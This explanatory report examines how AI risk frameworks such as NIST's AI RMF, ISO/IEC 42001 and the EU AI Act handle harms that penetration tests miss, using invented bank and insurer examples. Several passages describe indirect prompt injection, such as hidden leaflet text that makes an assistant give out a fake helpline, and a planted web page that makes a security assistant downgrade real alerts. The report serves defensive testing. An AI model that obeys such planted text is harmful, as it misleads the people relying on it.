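# How AI risk management frameworks handle harms that security testing cannot detect

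## What the frameworks are and what they ask for

An AI risk management framework is a public method for working out what harm an AI system could do, how likely and how serious that harm is, and what to do about it. Governments and standards bodies write these frameworks, and the organisations that build or use AI apply them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the main American one, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in 2023.

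Most organisations already test their computer security, which shows whether an attacker can get into a system. But an AI system can do damage with no attacker inside it. For example, a chat assistant on a bank's website may help a customer write convincing scam messages. This is misuse, which means using the system through its normal interface for a purpose that harms others. The assistant may also give vaguer answers to people who write in imperfect English. This is harmful bias, which means systematically worse results for some groups without good reason. Or it may wrongly tell a borrower that missing a payment has no consequences. This is an unsafe output, which means a false, dangerous or abusive answer that reaches someone who did not seek harm. All three are behavioural harms, meaning damage to people or organisations from what a model outputs or does, whether or not anyone has broken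 into a system.

### What security testing checks

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. NIST's security glossary entry *penetration testing* collects seven definitions from official publications, all of which concern security features, vulnerabilities or compromise. In the most detailed definition, testers imitate real attacks, often on live systems and data, using the same tools as attackers. They mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would. For example, a tester might guess the password of a forgotten test server and find a file there with the key to the customer database.

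Penetration testing is meant to provide reassurance as much as to find vulnerabilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in LIMSWiki's *Penetration test*, describes it as a "method for gaining assurance in the security of an IT system". The payment card industry's data security standard requires these tests on a regular schedule and after system changes, so any sizeable bank will have many penetration test reports before it buys its first chat assistant.

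An infrastructure audit checks servers, accounts, configurations and suppliers against a list of security controls, which are safeguards such as a second login step or an encrypted backup. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, an information security procedure separate from the AI RMF, includes this work in its "Assess" step. Assessors determine whether the controls are in place, work as intended and meet the system's security and privacy requirements. They write a report, and the organisation then fixes the deficiencies or schedules the fixes. In their NIST guide to technical security testing, Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) give finding vulnerabilities in a system or network and verifying compliance with a policy as examples of what such testing is for.

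Both kinds of check protect the same three properties of information, which OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, defines along these lines:

- **Confidentiality**: only people with permission can see the information.
- **Integrity**: nobody can improperly change or destroy it.
- **Availability**: people who need it can get it reliably and on time.

NIST defines information security as preserving these three properties by preventing *unauthorised* acts, such as reading, leaking, altering or destroying data without permission. A customer who asks a bank's assistant for a scam message is authorised to be on the website, and getting the message exposes no secret, alters no record and takes no server down.

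### What counts as risk in the AI RMF

The AI RMF defines risk more broadly, as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. NIST adapted this definition from ISO 31000, a general risk management standard. The event can be of any kind, such as a break-in, a wrong answer or a run of unfair loan decisions. NIST gives no formula for combining probability and magnitude, and it does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Each organisation has to decide both for itself, within the limits set by law and its industry's rules.

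NIST sorts the possible harms by who or what suffers them. *Framing AI risks*, a consultancy's summary of NIST's scheme, gives examples for each heading:

- **Harm to people** covers damage to a person's civil liberties, rights or safety, discrimination against a group, and harm to society at large.
- **Harm to an organisation** covers damage to its operations or its reputation, security breaches and loss of money.
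- **Harm to an ecosystem**, in the broad sense of a large connected system, covers damage to the global financial system, to supply chains or to the natural environment.

Security breaches appear in that list once, beside loss of money. Most of the harms can occur without a breach, though a breach can cause several of the other harms on the list, as when stolen records expose customers to fraud.

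NIST also warns that the communities a system may harm are not always the ones who operate it. The scam message, for example, hurts someone who has never opened the bank's website. An organisation that looks for harm only in its customers' complaints would miss that victim.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

Alongside the harms, the AI RMF lists seven characteristics that a trustworthy AI system should have. In plain words, such a system is:

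1. **Valid and reliable**: it does the job it is for, and goes on doing it under the conditions of expected use.
2. **Safe**: under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
3. **Secure and resilient**: it keeps intruders out, and it withstands or recovers from unexpected events.
4. **Accountable and transparent**: people who deal with it can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
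5. **Explainable and interpretable**: people can learn how it works and what a given output means in context.
6. **Privacy-enhanced**: it safeguards people's personal information and their control over it.
7. **Fair, with harmful bias managed**: it does not treat groups of people worse without good reason.

Conventional information security falls entirely within the third of NIST's seven characteristics. NIST calls an AI system secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use, and it refers readers to its existing cybersecurity guidance for the details. A clean penetration test and a clean infrastructure audit are therefore evidence about that one characteristic and, to some extent, privacy. NIST lists "highly secure but unfair systems" among the undesirable results.

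The characteristics on the list overlap. In the same passage on security, NIST extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data". On that reading, a security team that tests whether strangers can talk the bank's assistant into writing scam messages is doing security work, and misuse falls partly under security and resilience and partly under safety. Harmful bias does not fall under security, and neither do most of the unsafe outputs that occur in ordinary use, which fall under validity and safety.

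NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics, and it expects some characteristics to conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce, which may then affect fairness. Analysis can be used to measure such a trade-off, but NIST leaves the choice to people, who should make it openly and be able to justify it.

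### The four functions

The working part of the framework is its Core, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides into four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility under Govern, identifies possible harms in context under Map, assesses them under Measure, and acts on them under Manage. Each function has categories, which are divided into subcategories. Each subcategory describes, in a sentence or short paragraph, an outcome the organisation should achieve.

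| Function | What an organisation has at the end | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, clear roles, trained staff, an inventory of its AI systems | 6 | 19 |
| Map | A record of the system's purpose, users, setting and possible harms, full enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Documented tests and metrics, their results, and a way to track risks over time | 4 | 22 |
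| Manage | Risks in order of priority, a response to each of the important ones, plans for monitoring and incidents | 4 | 13 |

That makes 19 categories and 72 subcategories. For example, the second category in the Measure function, Measure 2, is that "AI systems are evaluated for trustworthy characteristics". It has thirteen subcategories, including Measure 2.7, which covers security and resilience, and Measure 2.11, which is that "Fairness and bias – as identified in the map function – are evaluated" and that the organisation should document the results.

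Neither Measure 2.11, on fairness, nor Measure 2.7, on security, contains a metric, test procedure or pass mark. Security teams can rely on decades of established practice instead, but the people responsible for fairness have to choose a method and defend it. Measure 2.11 also depends on what was identified in the Map function. If nobody recorded during mapping that some customers write in imperfect English, nobody has a reason to test whether those customers get worse answers.

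For the bank, the path of that one risk through the Core would run roughly as follows:

1. Under Govern 2.3, senior executives take responsibility for decisions about the assistant's risks.
2. Under Map 1.1, staff record who will use the assistant, for what and in what setting, including customers whose first language is not English.
3. Under Map 5.1, they estimate how likely it is that those customers get worse answers and how much harm that would do. The evidence can include past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders.
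4. Under Measure 2.11, they test for the difference and document what they find.
5. Under Manage 1.2 and 1.3, they rank the risk against the others and choose a response. NIST's options are to mitigate the risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it.
6. Under Manage 1.4, they document the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards.
7. Under Manage 4.1, they monitor the assistant once it is live and take in reports from users.

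NIST states that the AI RMF Core is neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence, though it expects most users to put Govern in place first and then go on to Map. It wants the work to continue for as long as a system is in use, because the system's context and capabilities change. Organisations may also choose which categories to apply. An outsider therefore learns very little from a company's statement that it "follows the AI RMF" unless the company also says which subcategories it took on and what it produced for each. Under Measure 1.1, organisations should document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. NIST also publishes a companion Playbook of more concrete suggested actions, which is also optional.

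The work rarely falls to one organisation. The bank is a deployer, which puts a model to use, and it probably bought the model from the developer that built it. NIST holds that everyone involved shares responsibility for a trustworthy system, and it notes that a deployer may not recognise that its particular use carries risks the developer never considered. The developer often does not know how customers will use the model. It may also keep its risk measurements private, which leaves the bank to judge the assistant largely on its own tests.

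NIST is revising AI RMF 1.0, partly to remove references that the White House objected to in July 2025, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). It had not released a new version by early December 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September 2026 executive order telling federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the framework has kept its name.

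### The other instruments

The AI RMF and its Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) are voluntary. NIST released the profile in July 2024 to apply the framework to generative models, which produce text, images and other content. The profile lists twelve risks that these models create or make worse. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts more than two hundred suggested actions in the profile, each tied to one of the framework's four functions.

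Three international standards cover related topics. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish them, and all three are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires them.

- **ISO/IEC 23894** is guidance on AI risk, and adapts the general method of ISO 31000 to AI.
- **ISO/IEC 42001**, from December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and review cycles through which an organisation runs its AI work. An accredited body can certify an organisation against it, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with a yearly check.
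- **ISO/IEC 42005** is guidance on impact assessment, the study of how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for such an assessment where the potential impact is high.

An organisation can be certified against 42001 but not against 23894, which contains only guidance. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless groups both under the label "certifiable". Dhiman points out that 42001 governs an organisation's processes but leaves open what counts as a high or unacceptable risk. The bank could therefore hold a valid 42001 certificate and still run an assistant that gives some customers worse answers.

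The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the only law among these instruments. It sorts AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, bans some practices and places most of its duties on high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management process, govern their data, allow for human oversight and meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under an amendment agreed in May 2026, those duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027. If the bank used AI to decide who gets a loan, that use would be high-risk. A chat assistant that only answers questions would probably fall in a lower tier, where the main duty is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

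## What a penetration test can and cannot find in an AI system

The value of a passed penetration test depends on what the testers were trying to achieve. This matters when somebody first asks for tests of bias or misuse, because a colleague is likely to reply that the system has already passed its penetration test.

### What testers count as success

NIST's 2008 guide to technical security testing divides a penetration test into four phases. During planning, the testers and the managers agree on rules and goals, and no testing takes place. During discovery, the testers collect network addresses, staff contact details and software version numbers, and compare what they find with databases of known vulnerabilities. During the attack phase, they try to exploit those vulnerabilities. Reporting takes place alongside the other three phases. The testers often return to discovery after an attack,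 because once they have access to one machine they can see others that were not visible from outside.

The testers try to gain access they should not have. They succeed if they get into a system without permission, raise their privileges (from ordinary employee to administrator, for example), reach data that should be closed to them, or knock out a service. The guide lists eight types of flaw behind most successful exploits. All eight are defects in code or settings, such as insecure default settings, wrong file permissions, or a web form that passes database commands typed by a visitor straight to the database.

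Some testers also trick people. They may phone the help desk, pose as an employee and ask for a new password. Even this call succeeds only if the tester gets the password and can use it to gain access.

A clean result therefore shows only that these testers did not get in under these rules and at that time. The guide suggests that one test a year may be enough, given the cost and the risk of damage to live systems. An AI system can change a good deal between yearly tests if the developer updates the model, or if the deployer edits its instructions or gives it new documents to search.

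A penetration test that finds no security flaws does not show whether the model behaves as intended. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) explains that developers of conventional software write its intended behaviour as explicit instructions. A tester who gains control of the database can work out fairly directly what an attacker could make the software do. A trained model's behaviour instead depends on patterns it has learned and the text it is given, so it can go wrong, for example by producing biased output, even when every password, server and file is secure.

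### Four classes of failure

The example used from here on is invented. A health insurer runs an AI assistant that answers members' questions about cover, claims and where to find care, using the insurer's policy documents and the leaflets that clinics upload to its directory. Once a month, the assistant also ranks members by how much they seem to need extra nursing support, and nurses phone the people at the top of the list. The insurer bought the underlying model from a developer, which makes the insurer a deployer.

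An outside firm spends two weeks attacking the website, the staff accounts and the member database. It finds two weak settings, which the insurer fixes. A retest finds nothing more, so the assistant passes its penetration test.

Failures of such an assistant fall into four classes, according to who causes them and how. Here is one possible harm of each:

- **Intrusion**: an attacker compromises the infrastructure. A criminal gets hold of an administrator's password and copies members' medical records.
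- **Steering**: an attacker leaves the infrastructure alone and steers the model through an open channel. The owner of a sham clinic hides a line of white text in a leaflet, telling the assistant to give out a false number for the claims helpline. Members ring it and read out their bank details.
- **Misuse**: an authorised user turns the system to a harmful end. A member asks which dates and symptoms would make a claim for treatment that never happened look genuine, and gets a useful answer.
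- **Ordinary-use harm**: nobody attacks and nobody means any harm. The ranking puts members who rarely see a doctor below equally ill members who go often, so the nurses never phone some of the people who most need a call.

The last class takes in both harmful bias and most unsafe outputs. NIST's work on incidents covers a similar range. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a report that came out of a May 2026 workshop, includes cyberattacks on AI systems and also harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". ("SI" is super intelligence, the new official term for AI.)

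The categories can overlap. Suppose a member talks the assistant into showing another member's records. The member used an open channel, but the result is exposed data, and any competent penetration tester who tried it would count it as a success. A conventional test can therefore find steering that leads to access, exposed data or disruption. It would probably miss the false helpline number, because the assistant is allowed to give anyone a phone number.

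### How steering works

A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has looked up as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only read. Planting instructions in such material is called indirect prompt injection. Researchers have tried to rank trusted instructions higher or keep them structurally separate from other text, but Allahbakhsh and colleagues judge the separation still fragile, and hard to check in systems that work through many steps.

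They compare a steered model to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf. The insurer's assistant fits the description. The owner of the sham clinic exploits members' trust in the assistant without stealing credentials or gaining new access. Criminals are already developing tools for this kind of attack, as Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

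### A proposal to widen the test

Allahbakhsh and colleagues want to keep conventional penetration testing and extend what counts as success. On their definition, an attacker has penetrated an AI system if, within a stated threat model, the attacker can realistically cause AI-governed behaviour that defeats an operational objective. Three parts of the definition need explaining:

- *AI-governed behaviour* is anything the system does that a trained model has materially shaped, such as an answer, a ranking or the use of a tool.
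- An *operational objective* is an outcome that the system ought to preserve even under attack. It has to be specific enough to test, so "the assistant should be trustworthy" does not qualify.
- A *threat model* is a statement of who the attacker is and what that attacker can reach.

Breaking into a server still counts as one way to make the system violate an objective. So does a planted document.

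The worked example is an assistant in a security operations centre, the office where a company's analysts watch for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up suspicious websites and recommends how serious each alert is. One of its objectives is not to downgrade or close a serious alert without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The attacker has no login and cannot alter the model, but controls some of the material the assistant will read, such as a web page connected with the intrusion. The attacker disguises the page as a software update notice and adds text instructing automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives. If the assistant takes that text as an instruction, it downgrades the alert, and the analysts may not look at a real intrusion until much later.

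The assistant has failed at the one thing the company installed it to do, but by the usual criteria this attacker has achieved nothing, because they bypassed no login, ran no code on the company's machines and took no data from the assistant.

Testing for this would go roughly as follows:

1. The testers write down the objective, and decide in advance what counts as failure. A lowered severity rating would count, as would a summary that leaves out the key evidence.
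2. They run a known serious alert with no planted text, to confirm that the assistant rates it correctly and passes it to an analyst.
3. They plant the text somewhere the attacker could really have put it, and run the same alert again.
4. They repeat the run many times, recording the model version, the documents retrieved and the number of failures.
5. They report the whole chain, from what the attacker did to the objective that failed.

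Repeated runs are necessary because a model may respond differently to the same input. If an attack works one time in fifty, ten independent runs will miss it about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Allahbakhsh and colleagues think the number of runs should depend on how much harm a failure would do, but they list how many are enough as an open problem. The example in their proposal illustrates the definition but has no measured results, so it is not evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

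The proposal still has a practical advantage. A penetration test covers only what the client has authorised, so a client who lists only servers and accounts will get a test of only those. Under the wider definition, the client also has to say which behaviours the testers may challenge, and whether they may plant documents or feed the system false records. The insurer would therefore add the clinic leaflets to the scope, along with an objective such as "the assistant gives out only contact details that the insurer has approved".

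### Not every error is a penetration

A wider definition could easily become too wide. Language models make plenty of mistakes, and a tester who reported each one as a security breach would soon lose the client's attention. Allahbakhsh and colleagues guard against this by sorting results into five outcomes:

| Outcome | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | An attacker can feasibly make the system violate an objective |
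| Conditional penetration | The same, but only under certain settings or permissions |
| Behavioural susceptibility | An attacker can change the behaviour, but not so far as to violate an objective |
| Non-security model failure | The system behaves wrongly, but the testers found no way for an attacker to cause it |
| No observed penetration | None of the attacks tried succeeded, which does not prove the system secure |

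Without shared rules like these, one tester may rate a single bad answer as a critical vulnerability while another dismisses repeated manipulation as a model quality issue. The paper also rejects findings such as "the model was fooled" as too vague to act on.

Ordinary-use harm falls in the fourth row of that table. If the security assistant misreads a log and downgrades the alert on its own, with no planted web page, the company misses the same intrusion and suffers the same damage. But there has been no penetration, because no adversary caused the error. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that penetration testing deals with failures that an adversary induces, "not failure in general", and that the rest may belong to quality assurance. The run without planted text in step 2 might catch such an error, but it covers only the few alerts that the testers picked for their attack.

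At the insurer, testers who worked this way would have a good chance of finding the hidden line in the leaflet. They would have no reason to examine the nursing ranking, which nobody has attacked, and they would not look into the case of a member who describes chest pain, asks whether it can wait until Monday, and is told that it can. Testers can sensibly leave these failures to others as long as someone else is responsible for them. If the insurer has a security team but no one in charge of the quality of the assistant's answers, no one is responsible for acting on a result marked "non-security model failure".

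A test could also cover misuse, since the definition doesn't exclude authorised users as adversaries, and so could include the member with the false claim. But the result would count as a penetration only if it violated one of the insurer's stated objectives. If the insurer has listed only speed, accuracy and the protection of its own money, an assistant that helps a member defraud a different company violates none of them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives depend on context and are partly value judgements, so the organisation has to decide whose losses matter. The AI RMF puts that decision under Map, well before any testing.

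### Which test reaches which class

Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make an AI system behave badly, overlaps with penetration testing, which is broader. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want to join the two. They would count a red team's result as a penetration finding once it shows a feasible route for an attacker and a violated objective. The table below compares these methods with the infrastructure audit and with tests for harm that occurs without an attacker.

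| | Intrusion | Steering | Misuse | Ordinary-use harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional penetration test | Yes | Only where it ends in access, exposed data or disruption | No | No |
| Infrastructure audit | Yes, by checking safeguards | Partly, by checking which tools and data the assistant can reach | No | No |
| Wider penetration test | Yes | Yes | Where it violates a stated objective | No |
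| Red teaming | Rarely | Yes | Yes | By accident |
| Bias tests and tests of ordinary use | No | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" means that the method can find failures of that class, but a particular test may not look for them. For example, a red team that spends its whole budget on planted documents will not learn whether the system makes false claims.

### Why software testing in general falls short

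AI is also difficult for kinds of software testing other than security testing. Appendix B of the AI RMF, a two-page comparison of AI with traditional software, lists ways in which AI brings new or greater risks, and several of its points bear directly on testing. NIST gives no data or worked cases to support the list, so it is best read as the agency's expert judgement.

A tester of conventional software usually compares the program's output with the correct output. For an AI system, the correct output (the "ground truth") may be unavailable or may not exist. If no nurse called a member, the insurer has no record of how that member would have fared after a call, so it cannot mark each place in the ranking right or wrong. The data behind the model may also be out of date or a poor match for the people the model now serves.

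Conventional software also tends to stay the same until somebody changes it. An AI system may need more frequent maintenance because of what NIST calls data, model or concept drift, in which the incoming data, the model, or the relationship the model has learned no longer matches the original conditions. If a new drug keeps some patients out of hospital, the insurer's ranking could get worse even if nobody changes the code. When a developer retrains a model, even an unintended change may fundamentally alter how it performs.

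Many AI systems are also too large for anyone to read through as a programmer reads code, because they contain billions or even trillions of what NIST calls "decision points". NIST adds that it is harder to predict how large pre-trained models will fail, and that using them can make results harder to reproduce. The insurer inherited all of these problems when it bought its model ready-made.

NIST also describes the standards for testing AI software as underdeveloped, and says that in all but the simplest cases developers cannot document AI work as thoroughly as people expect of traditional engineering. Even deciding what to test is difficult, because the insurer's members can ask the assistant anything, in any words, whereas a web form has a limited number of fields.

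The last item on the list is an inability to predict or detect side effects "beyond statistical measures". This matters a great deal for harmful bias. A nurse reading one month's call list will see nothing wrong, because everyone on it is ill and could use a call. The insurer will notice the members who are missing from it only if it compares groups across thousands of members.

Appendix B then turns to the guidance that existed before the AI RMF, and names five things that it could not do:

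- adequately manage harmful bias
- confront the risks of generative AI
- comprehensively address attacks on machine learning, such as evasion (inputs designed to make a model err), model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) and membership inference (working out whether a particular person's data was used in training)
- account for the many points at which an attacker can reach an AI system
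- deal with the risks of third-party AI and of models put to work outside the purpose or field they were trained for

So the older frameworks were incomplete even on security, and a team that followed them closely in 2022 could have missed steering. Some of the gaps have narrowed since the list was published in January 2023. For example, NIST's Generative AI Profile addresses the second gap on the list.

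Not everyone at NIST stresses the differences. "AI systems in many ways are just smart software", Victoria Pillitteri told a NIST workshop, according to OODA Loop's *NIST’s AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. On that view, organisations can largely adapt their existing controls. This is surely right for intrusion. The insurer's member database needs the same protection whether or not an AI model reads from it, and Appendix B itself recommends NIST's existing cybersecurity and privacy frameworks for the security and privacy parts of the work. But access controls cannot show whether the insurer's ranking is fair.

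### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft that NIST (2026) released on 9 November, sets out a taxonomy of attacks and the defences against them. It is open for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The edition that NIST (2025) published the year before uses the same structure.

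The insurer's security team could use the draft to plan tests of the clinic leaflets and to describe the results in terms that other organisations share. The draft would be little help with the nursing ranking, which involves no attacker, because the taxonomy classifies failures by an attacker's goals and capabilities.

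## Deciding which harms count and how much risk is acceptable

The insurer will not test the nursing ranking for fairness until someone has written down that an unfair ranking is a harm. Someone also has to decide how unfair the ranking can be before the insurer refuses to use it. The AI RMF puts most of this work under its Govern and Map functions. There are four tasks: naming who can stop a release, describing the use and the people it affects, listing the harms, and setting a limit for each one. The insurer should finish all four before testing, because people who choose a limit after seeing the results can easily choose one that the results already meet.

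In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar draw on audits of more than fifty AI systems to argue that systems discriminate mainly because no process required anyone to check fairness before release. They give no figures for this claim, and they work for Eticas, which sells AI audits.

### Who can stop a release

NIST wants organisations to document who does what (Govern 2.1), set out who oversees each AI system (Govern 3.2), and assign responsibility for switching off a system that misbehaves (Manage 2.4). It makes senior executives responsible for decisions about risk, but otherwise leaves each organisation to choose who gets these powers. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews the output, on what evidence,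 and with what authority to overrule it.

The insurer can answer those three questions as follows. The chief medical officer decides on the nursing ranking and on anything the assistant tells members about symptoms. The officer sees the full test results, because a summary from the project team might leave out unfavorable ones. Only the chief executive can overrule the officer, and must do so in writing. The project manager has no vote because they earn a bonus for launching on time.

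The same people need the power to switch the system off after launch, with a deputy for nights and weekends. They should also treat each model update from the developer as a new release.

### The use and the people it affects

Besides the system's purpose, users and setting, the record under Map 1.1 covers what those users expect and which laws apply. Under Map 2.2 an organisation adds the limits of what the system knows and how people will use its output. The insurer's description might read:

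> The assistant answers questions about coverage, claims and where to find care, in English and Spanish, at any hour. It should not give medical advice, but members will ask for it. Once a month it ranks all 200,000 members, and nurses phone the top 2,000. The nurses see names and phone numbers, but not why those members ranked highly.

The last sentence shows a problem before any testing. A nurse who can't see why a member is on the list is unlikely to notice that the ranking is wrong.

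The assistant also affects people who do not use it. The ranking covers members who have never opened the assistant, and they will not complain about missing a call they did not know they might get. Relatives act on what members tell them. Other insurers and their customers pay for false claims that the assistant helps to write. Clinics that the assistant never mentions lose patients.

An organisation will not think of all these people by itself, so NIST recommends asking outsiders. In September 2022, four months before NIST published the final framework, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) objected that the second draft gave affected communities only a "consultative" role, and asked NIST to treat them as decision-makers. It also wanted people to be able to opt out of an algorithm's evaluation without penalty, correct wrong information and contest a decision.

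The final text provides for appeals in Measure 3.3 and Manage 4.1. But it still treats affected communities only as people to consult, and Measure 1.3 calls for consulting them only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An organisation with a high tolerance for a risk can therefore also decide that it need not consult the people who would bear it.

### Whether to use AI at all

Once Map is complete, an organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. The ACLU thought the draft gave too little help with this decision and made abandoning a system sound drastic. It thought dropping a system should be routine, for instance when the system costs too much or does slightly more harm than a simpler method. In its example, an agency might spend millions building software to catch fraudulent benefit claims, millions more auditing it, and still more compensating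 people whose benefits it wrongly stopped, when paying a few more false claims could cost less.

The ACLU recommended that organisations record the alternatives they considered, including non-AI ones, and keep comparing them after launch. It also wanted organisations to publish the conditions under which they would withdraw a system. It asked NIST to publish case studies that end with an organisation abandoning a system, as Amazon did with a hiring tool that was biased against women.

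The final text partly addresses this. NIST says Map informs a decision about "the need for an AI solution", and Manage 1.1 calls for a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed. Manage 2.1 calls for organisations to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods". However, that comparison comes under Manage, when an organisation may already have paid for months of development and testing. None of the 72 subcategories requires an organisation to publish its conditions for withdrawal.

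The insurer would do better to compare the ranking with alternatives at the start. Its nurses currently work from hospital discharge lists and doctors' referrals. It could also try a simple points score based on age, diagnoses and recent admissions, which anyone could check by hand. The ACLU cites evidence that for some large classes of tasks, a formula with a few variables outperforms more sophisticated AI. If the points score identifies the same people, the insurer has no reason to take on the risks of the ranking.

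### Listing the harms

A useful entry in a list of harms describes damage to somebody, but many published lists also include causes of harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that a list may put "dataset bias" beside "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". Only discriminatory outcomes are a harm. Dataset bias is one way the harm comes about, and lack of team diversity is a possible root cause. Testers can measure the harm, look for the ways it comes about, and recommend changes to its root causes, but only if the list separates the three.

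Harm also implies a comparison, because someone has to be worse off than they would otherwise have been. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile, notes in a footnote that when a model treats groups differently, people can disagree about the right baseline, and so about whether the difference is a harm. The profile therefore uses examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would be with no AI system.

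The insurer's choice of baseline determines whether its main worry counts as a harm. If the ranking leaves out a member whose doctor would have referred them for a nurse's call, that member is worse off than under the old system. A member who rarely sees a doctor would probably not have been referred under the old system either, so by NIST's clearest test the ranking does them no harm. But it does harm them when the comparison is with equally ill members who get a call. The insurer should record and test both comparisons, because a report that used only the old system as its baseline could truthfully find no harm.

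The profile's twelve risks are a good starting point for listing the harms that count. The third column of the table below applies the previous section's account of penetration tests and infrastructure audits to each risk.

| Risk in the profile | What it covers | Would a conventional security test touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | No |
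| Confabulation | False content that a model states confidently | No |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice to commit crimes or self-harm | No |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data, and sensitive facts that a model infers | Partly: exposed records, but not inferences |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing power that training and use require | No |
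| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike | No |
| Human-AI configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, or become emotionally entangled with it | No |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including mass disinformation | No |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself | Partly: attacks on the system, but not help for hackers |
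| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets | Partly: stolen secrets, but not copying |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent | No |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models and software from suppliers that nobody has properly vetted or can trace | Partly: supplier checks, but rarely the training data |

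A conventional security test covers only four of the twelve risks, each in part. Coverage is incomplete even for information security, because a penetration tester will try to break into the insurer's assistant but will not usually check whether the assistant would write a convincing phishing email for someone to send elsewhere.

Some rows will not matter to the insurer. A text-only assistant produces no images, and the developer is better placed to test for weapons knowledge. The insurer should still record, under Measure 1.1, why it set those rows aside. Other rows, such as human-AI configuration, matter more to a health insurer than expected, because its nurses may come to trust a ranking when they cannot see how it was produced.

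The profile has limits as a prompt for identifying harms. NIST restricted it to risks that had evidence behind them in July 2024, leaving out speculative ones. Its section on weapons cites research which found that chatbots gave minimal help beyond what a search engine offered, a finding too old to rely on in late 2026. The headings are less dated, although testers in one red-teaming exercise found some of them too vague. The profile also mostly lists bad outputs and their effects. Chaturvedi and colleagues instead group harms by the stage at which they begin, so they include exploitative data-labelling work and the later damage done when a model's output displaces professional judgement.

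### What EU law and ISO/IEC 42005 count as harm

The EU AI Act defines risk much as NIST does, but is more specific about which harms count. It requires providers of high-risk systems to look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so a system can do harm in the Act's sense even if nobody is injured or loses money. But a false claim that costs a rival insurer money fits this definition less easily than NIST's, which includes financial loss to organisations.

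Providers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In the Act, this means use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour, including honest mistakes. A member who asks the insurance assistant about chest pain is misusing it in this sense, even though they intend no harm.

For general-purpose models, the Act adds the category of systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must assess this risk. That assessment may cover help with biological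 weapons, but the insurer will not learn from it whether its Spanish-speaking members get correct answers about their cover.

Under ISO/IEC 42005, an organisation describes the reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society, including those from failure and misuse. It also sets thresholds for uses it regards as sensitive or wants to restrict. The standard leaves the organisation to decide how much impact is too much. It is useful to the insurer mainly because it covers benefits as well as harms. A nurse's call benefits the person who receives it, and the question about the ranking is largely who misses out.

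For a high-risk use, the insurer could start from NIST's broad list of harms and check that each one affecting health, safety or a fundamental right has the tests and records that EU law requires. The EU AI Act classifies risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. Answering questions and ranking people to phone are different uses, but using that ranking to set premiums would be high-risk.

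### Checking the list for gaps

One way to look for missing harms is to compare a list with somebody else's, entry by entry. Galdon Clavell and colleagues did this with their own taxonomy, which Eticas uses to plan audits. In July 2026 it had 70 active risk subcategories in ten categories. They took the twelve risks of the Generative AI Profile and looked for each one in the taxonomy:

- Seven had direct coverage.
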